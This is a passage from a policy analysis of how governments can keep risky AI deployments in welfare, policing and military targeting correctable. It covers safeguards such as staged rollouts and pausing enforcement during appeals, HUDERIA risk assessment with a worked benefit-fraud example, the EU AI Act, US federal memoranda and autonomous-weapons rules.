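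Someone who judges policies by people's rights may refuse to add up gains and losses at all. Rawls objected in 1971 that adding them up across a society ignores the difference between one person and another. On this view, no saving to other people, however large, can answer the complaint of an innocent man in jail.

Economists usually defend adding up gains and losses on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This defence is weakest when harm is irreversible, because nobody can compensate a person who has died. The winners also often pay nothing in practice, and many families of people killed in air strikes have received no compensation.

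A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that a government must still choose, even if it refuses to calculate. Every police force arrests some innocent people and every ambulance service causes some crashes, so a ban on all risks to people who do not benefit would shut down both services. The people left unprotected by a delay also have rights. Sunstein accepts that some losses have no substitute but argues that governments still put at least an implicit price on them whenever they decide how much to spend on prevention. He also warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on those least able to bear it, as it would on the claimants waiting twelve weeks for a decision.

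The defender can also give extra weight to losses suffered by people who gain nothing. In the worked example, multiplying the loss by 1.6 is enough to make irreversible deployment a bad choice. This doesn't answer the objection, because a large enough gain to everyone else will still outweigh the loss under any fixed weight. Even if the agency multiplied the loss by ten, deployment would be justified if the gain were 650 instead of 100.

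The law of war already combines the two approaches. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the advantage, but allows an attack that will incidentally kill some civilians if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain. A welfare ministry could do the same. It could rule out ending anyone's income based on a score that nobody can explain, and use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the remaining systems. This is more defensible than relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, though someone still has to decide which harms to rule out absolutely.

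The hardest cases are those where people may die whether or not the system is deployed. For example, software might kill some civilians by mistake but save others by shortening a war. On many rights-based views, killing a person is worse than failing to save one, so a small net saving of lives would fall far short of justifying the risk. A strict cost-benefit analyst would count both kinds of death equally.

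## Which safeguards and rules keep a deployment correctable?

A government that has decided to deploy a risky system can still make more of the harm reversible. It can begin with a few thousand cases, delay enforcement until a claimant has had a hearing, or keep enough trained staff to work without the software. Each safeguard protects against only some kinds of irreversibility, and many of the rules that require these safeguards exempt defence or intelligence.

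### Starting small

In a *staged rollout*, an agency introduces a system in one district, or for a limited number of cases, before extending it. This limits any loss that grows with the number of people exposed. It works only if officials are willing to stop, so the agency should decide beforehand which results will end the trial, while nobody's reputation depends on its success.

Suppose an office plans a trial of 1,000 cases and will stop if it finds two serious errors. This rule will stop the trial about 96% of the time if the true error rate is 5 in 1,000, about 26% of the time if it is 1 in 1,000, and almost never if it is 1 in 10,000. But a national system with that last error rate would make 100 serious errors in a million decisions.

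Medicine offers good evidence that monitoring a trial can save lives. In 1989 American researchers stopped giving patients two heart-rhythm drugs after an independent board reviewed the early results. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Doctors had been prescribing the drugs widely because they believed the drugs prevented deaths. Amsterdam likewise ended Smart Check after its pilot, but Robodebt's managers went ahead despite bad pilot results.

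### Waiting before acting

An agency can also delay enforcing a decision until any appeal is over, so that a wrong decision is still easy to undo. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, because a person with no other income may be destitute by the time a later hearing corrects the mistake. In 1976 the court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because it thought those recipients were less likely to be destitute. Half a century of practice shows that agencies can work under the rule, but it doesn't show how many evictions the rule has prevented.

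This safeguard does not protect people who never appeal. Many of the people Michigan's MiDAS software accused of fraud never saw the questionnaire, so a right to appeal would have done little for them unless the state also had to reach them first.

Police can wait for better evidence before making an arrest, when the suspect has no chance to appeal. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a facial-recognition match, or only on that match and a witness picking the person out of a line-up. The second restriction might have prevented the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York.

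An air strike can't be appealed, so someone inside the armed forces has to object beforehand. Independent vetting helps if the reviewer starts from different evidence. For the school in Minab, the reviewer would have had to look at a recent satellite image before reading the old classification. The result also has to reach the people who fire. The hospital that American aircraft destroyed in Kunduz in 2015 was on a list of protected sites, but the crew had taken off without loading the list.

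Some evidence suggests that restraint in targeting saves civilians. In July 2009 the American commander in Afghanistan restricted air strikes on houses. The United Nations attributed 596 civilian deaths that year to government and international forces, down from 828 in 2008, although civilian deaths overall rose. Other changes in the fighting may have contributed to the decline. The order limited when forces could strike but did not add independent reviewers.

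### Deleting data and keeping records

A *retention limit* requires an agency to delete data after a fixed time, which leaves less for a thief, an invading army or a later government to find. Such limits have both worked and failed in Britain. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 against the indefinite storage of innocent people's DNA, Parliament changed the law, and by 2013 the authorities had removed more than 1.7 million profiles from the national database. In 2012 the High Court found fault with how police kept custody photographs of innocent people, but police went on storing large numbers of them. A 2017 review left it mainly to the people photographed to request deletion. The difference suggests that a limit works better when the agency has to delete data without being asked.

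Deleting data does not remove copies that have already left the agency, and it can destroy evidence that a victim needs. An agency can reduce this loss of evidence by keeping a separate *decision log* of what the software produced, which version produced it, what the official saw and what the official did. Staff who make new decisions should not be able to search the log.

Logs don't prevent harm, but an agency without them may be unable to find the people it owes a remedy. It may not even be able to tell whether AI played a part, as happened after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

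### Being able to leave

A *manual fallback* protects an institution's ability to work without its software. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

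A benefits office could decide a sample of cases without software every month as practice. Occasional practice may not be enough, since the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study still examined some patients unaided and their detection rate fell anyway. A US bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential combat skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

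Contracts can also make it easier to leave a supplier by requiring the supplier to hand over the agency's data in a usable format and help with the move. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 addresses the opposite risk, that the supplier withdraws first. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), national security agencies are to write contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. But an agency that is free to leave still has to find a replacement. The Pentagon was free to drop Claude, but needed nearly eight months to do so.

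*Expiry dates* work against precedent and entrenched power, because those who want to continue a practice have to win a new vote. The American government's bulk collection of telephone records relied on a law that would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it several times while the programme was secret. Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. The law lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a replacement that ended bulk collection. The expiry date forced Congress to decide, but it achieved little until the public knew what the vote was about. Nor is an expiry date a credible threat when an agency cannot do without the system.

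### How HUDERIA weighs a harm

An agency that cannot afford every safeguard has to decide which harms matter most. The Council of Europe sets out a procedure for this in its HUDERIA guide. Its committee on AI adopted the general Methodology in November 2024, and its Committee of Ministers approved the first part of the Model, a set of supporting checklists, in February 2026. The procedure has four elements:

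1. Context-based risk analysis. A team describes the system, lists features that make harm more likely and identifies who could suffer. It also asks whether an existing process would solve the problem better.
2. Stakeholder engagement. The team consults people whom the system could affect, especially those with little influence over it.
3. Risk and impact assessment. The team studies each possible harm more closely and judges its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
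4. Mitigation plan. The team tries to avoid each harm. If it can't, it reduces the harm, then restores the victims' position, and pays compensation as a last resort.

The team repeats the review whenever the system or its surroundings change, until the agency retires the system. When the team has to set priorities, it considers how severe and how likely each harm is, and whether delay would make the harm harder to reverse.

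HUDERIA does not prescribe a formula for combining the four variables. A team may use a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules. The Council of Europe suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many.

The way an agency combines its risk scores can decide which harms it treats as urgent. Suppose it scores each variable from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst, and takes the average. A rare eviction might score 4 for scale, 1 for scope, 4 for reversibility and 1 for probability, which averages 2.5. A ten-dollar payment that reaches every claimant a day late might score 1, 4, 1 and 4, which also averages 2.5, so the agency would treat the two as equally urgent. It could avoid this with a rule that a grave, hard-to-reverse harm may not be rated low merely because it affects few people.

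### A benefit-fraud classifier

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software to flag 4,000 claims a year for suspected fraud, and 1,000 of those claimants are honest. The agency plans to stop payment the day a claim is flagged, and appeals take twelve weeks.

The team notes in the context analysis that many claimants have no other income and that the training data come only from past investigations. It decides the software is still worth considering because caseworkers miss a lot of fraud. Housing advisers then tell the team that local landlords begin evictions after two months of unpaid rent and many claimants do not open official letters. The team estimates that 5% of honest people whose payments stop will lose their homes.

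The agency could instead keep paying until a caseworker has reached the claimant and any appeal is over. The team expects caseworkers to fail to reach 100 of the honest claimants, whose payments will then stop.

| Variable | Payment stops at the flag | Payment continues until contact and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Very serious, because some people lose their homes | The same for anyone who still loses a home |
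| Scope | 1,000 honest people lose payments, and about 50 lose homes | 100 honest people lose payments, and about 5 lose homes |
| Reversibility | Low, because back pay does not restore a tenancy | Low for the five; high for the 900 still receiving payments, whose cases an official can close |
| Probability that a wrongly flagged person loses a home | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

Suppose the agency rates a very serious and barely reversible harm as high risk if its probability exceeds 1 in 100. Pausing enforcement then moves the classifier from high to moderate risk. Evictions are still just as hard to reverse, but far fewer people are evicted, and most of those wrongly flagged suffer only worry and paperwork.

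A weaker pause would not have this effect. If payments continued only for people who appealed, and 40% of the honest claimants appealed, the other 600 would lose their payments and about 30 would lose their homes. That is 3 in 100 of the honest claimants, which is still a high risk under the agency's rule.

The full pause also costs money. If the agency pays the 3,000 dishonest claimants $200 a week for another twelve weeks, it spends:

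3,000 × 12 × $200 = $7.2 million

Preventing the loss of 45 homes costs $160,000 per home, less whatever the agency later recovers. Hearing appeals in six weeks would halve the cost. HUDERIA gives prevention priority over compensation but does not specify how much an agency should spend on prevention.

The procedure also depends on the team's estimates being accurate. If the team assumed that 0.5% of honest claimants would lose their homes instead of 5%, the original plan would pass as a moderate risk with no pause. An outsider could challenge that assumption only if the agency published it.

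### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who receives public benefits. The European Commission can add uses in the same broad areas if they pose at least as great a risk as those already listed. One factor it must consider is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Under Article 7, outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. A ministry therefore could not oppose a new listing by arguing that refunds would make a rights violation easy to reverse.

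Legally, the criterion only guides the Commission when it changes the list. It does not ban irreversible uses or give a victim the right to sue. It puts a wrongful refusal that an official corrects the next day in the same category as a death, so it is less useful than HUDERIA for deciding which harm to tackle first.

Listing a system as high-risk creates duties that help with correction. Suppliers must design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The system must also keep automatic logs, but the minimum storage period is generally six months. In the Robodebt, Dutch, MiDAS and Horizon cases, the faults took at least about a year and a half to detect. An agency that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the early ones before anyone recognised the fault.

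The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave governments more time to comply with the Act. It postponed the duties for listed uses, such as those in welfare and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Meanwhile, agencies can keep installing systems that may be hard to withdraw by the time the duties apply.

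The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force takes over an army's face-search program for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use.

### American federal agencies

In the United States, the main rules for civilian agencies are in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. A system is not exempt because a person approves each decision. The memorandum presumes many uses to be high-impact, including benefit decisions, the identification of criminal suspects and face searches in public places.

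Before deployment, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight and invite feedback. People affected must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. But the agency does not have to pause enforcement during the appeal, so under the memorandum alone, the hypothetical fraud classifier could stop payments immediately.

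If a high-impact use does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publish a summary. Lock-in makes the second ground easier to claim, because the more an agency depends on a system, the more plausibly it can say that it cannot stop using it.

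Small pilots are also exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The practices do not bind intelligence agencies, and none of the memorandum applies to AI that is part of a national security system.

The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, so the memorandum would not cover some of the best-documented harms, such as those caused by Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas care algorithm. It also gives members of the public no rights that they could enforce in court.

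Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices. Outsiders can't easily judge how many did so properly, because agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of any finding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, but need only be ready to report their other compliance evidence to the Office of Management and Budget. One reason for doubt is that an inventory released by the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 listed ICE's use of the Mobile Fortify face-search app as high-impact and already deployed, although ICE had not finished the impact assessment that is supposed to come before deployment. ICE still had about two months until the deadline, so the entry does not show whether it eventually complied.

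### Weapons and targeting

The United States does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023, requires designers to build each weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the directive does not require a human in the loop.

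Some of the directive's requirements help keep errors correctable. A weapon that cannot carry out an engagement as its commander intended must break it off or request an operator's input before continuing. Its designers must also minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or let outsiders take control, according to the Congressional Research Service. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the military must test it again.

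However, the directive covers weapons, not software that only proposes targets. The missiles that hit the school in Minab could have met all of its requirements, because people had chosen the building from an outdated record.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set rules for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has since approved rules on the subject as part of a defence bill, and a House committee has approved a less detailed version, but the Arms Control Association considers final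 passage uncertain.

Military doctrine is moving towards more automation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that targeting guidance revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The guidance acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical rules, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice.

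Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including software that only advises on targets. The main branches of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must manage a system's risks from its design until its retirement. But JSP 936 is an internal policy, so the ministry judges its own compliance, and the family of someone killed abroad could not sue under it.

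No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any one member can block a decision. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

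Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people. Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delay matters because by 2028 more armies may have bought such weapons and set a precedent by using them in war, which would give more governments a reason to resist a ban.

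### What the rules reach

| Kind of irreversibility | Rules that reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lost life, health or years | HUDERIA; the AI Act and M-25-21 for civilian uses; Directive 3000.09 for weapons; JSP 936 for British defence | Directive 3000.09 leaves out software that only proposes targets |
| Information that has spread | HUDERIA; M-25-21's assessment of privacy risks; the AI Act's ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | No rule can recall every copy |
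| Loss of an institution's ability to manage without the system | M-25-21 recommends considering contract terms against lock-in | The civilian rules do not require agencies to rehearse manual work |
| Escalation between states | Directive 3000.09's limits on unintended attacks; political promises about nuclear weapons | No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons |
| Entrenched political power | HUDERIA's review of effects on democracy; the AI Act's ban on some kinds of social scoring and its duties for systems meant to influence elections | National security exemptions, and governments that control their own regulators |
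| Precedent | The AI Act's outright bans, which can stop a first use | M-25-21 exempts pilots, which are often the first use |

The rules work best against harm to identifiable people in civilian life. They are weakest where a loss builds up slowly inside an institution, or where preventing it depends on a rival state.

### The case for exempting defence and intelligence

Governments have practical reasons to exempt national security from AI rules. A public description of a targeting system could help an enemy deceive it. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the law of war already governs attacks. American officials can also point out that M-25-21 excludes national security systems because other policies cover them. *Speed over Caution*, an analysis of NSPM-11, reports that the memorandum orders a governance policy for those systems, and that this policy is to follow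 M-25-21 where appropriate.

Slow approval can also lead to deaths. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on drone defences that instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Under the memo, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials can grant time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is manageable. This is reasonable when soldiers are under attack, and the time limits on approvals keep those decisions open to correction. The memo also generally bars one service from repeating another's safety review of the same system for the same use. That saves time, but if the first reviewers miss a flaw, the other services may miss it too.

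Critics doubt that agencies will restrain themselves. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes commanders accountable through the chain of command and not to outside regulators. This gives responsibility to people who know the operation, but it also lets the same leadership weaken the checks on itself. The Pentagon did this before the Minab strike when it cut the team that mapped where civilians were.

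Governments have good reason not to publish how a secret system works, but independent reviewers with security clearance should still check it. Since 2016, British law has required both a minister and a judge to approve many of the intelligence services' most intrusive surveillance warrants. In an emergency, the services can begin without the judge's approval, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days and can cancel it. Cancelling the warrant can stop further intrusion and allow deletion of what the services have collected. A review three days after a missile strike would be too late, so the independent check would have to happen while planners were still building the target list.
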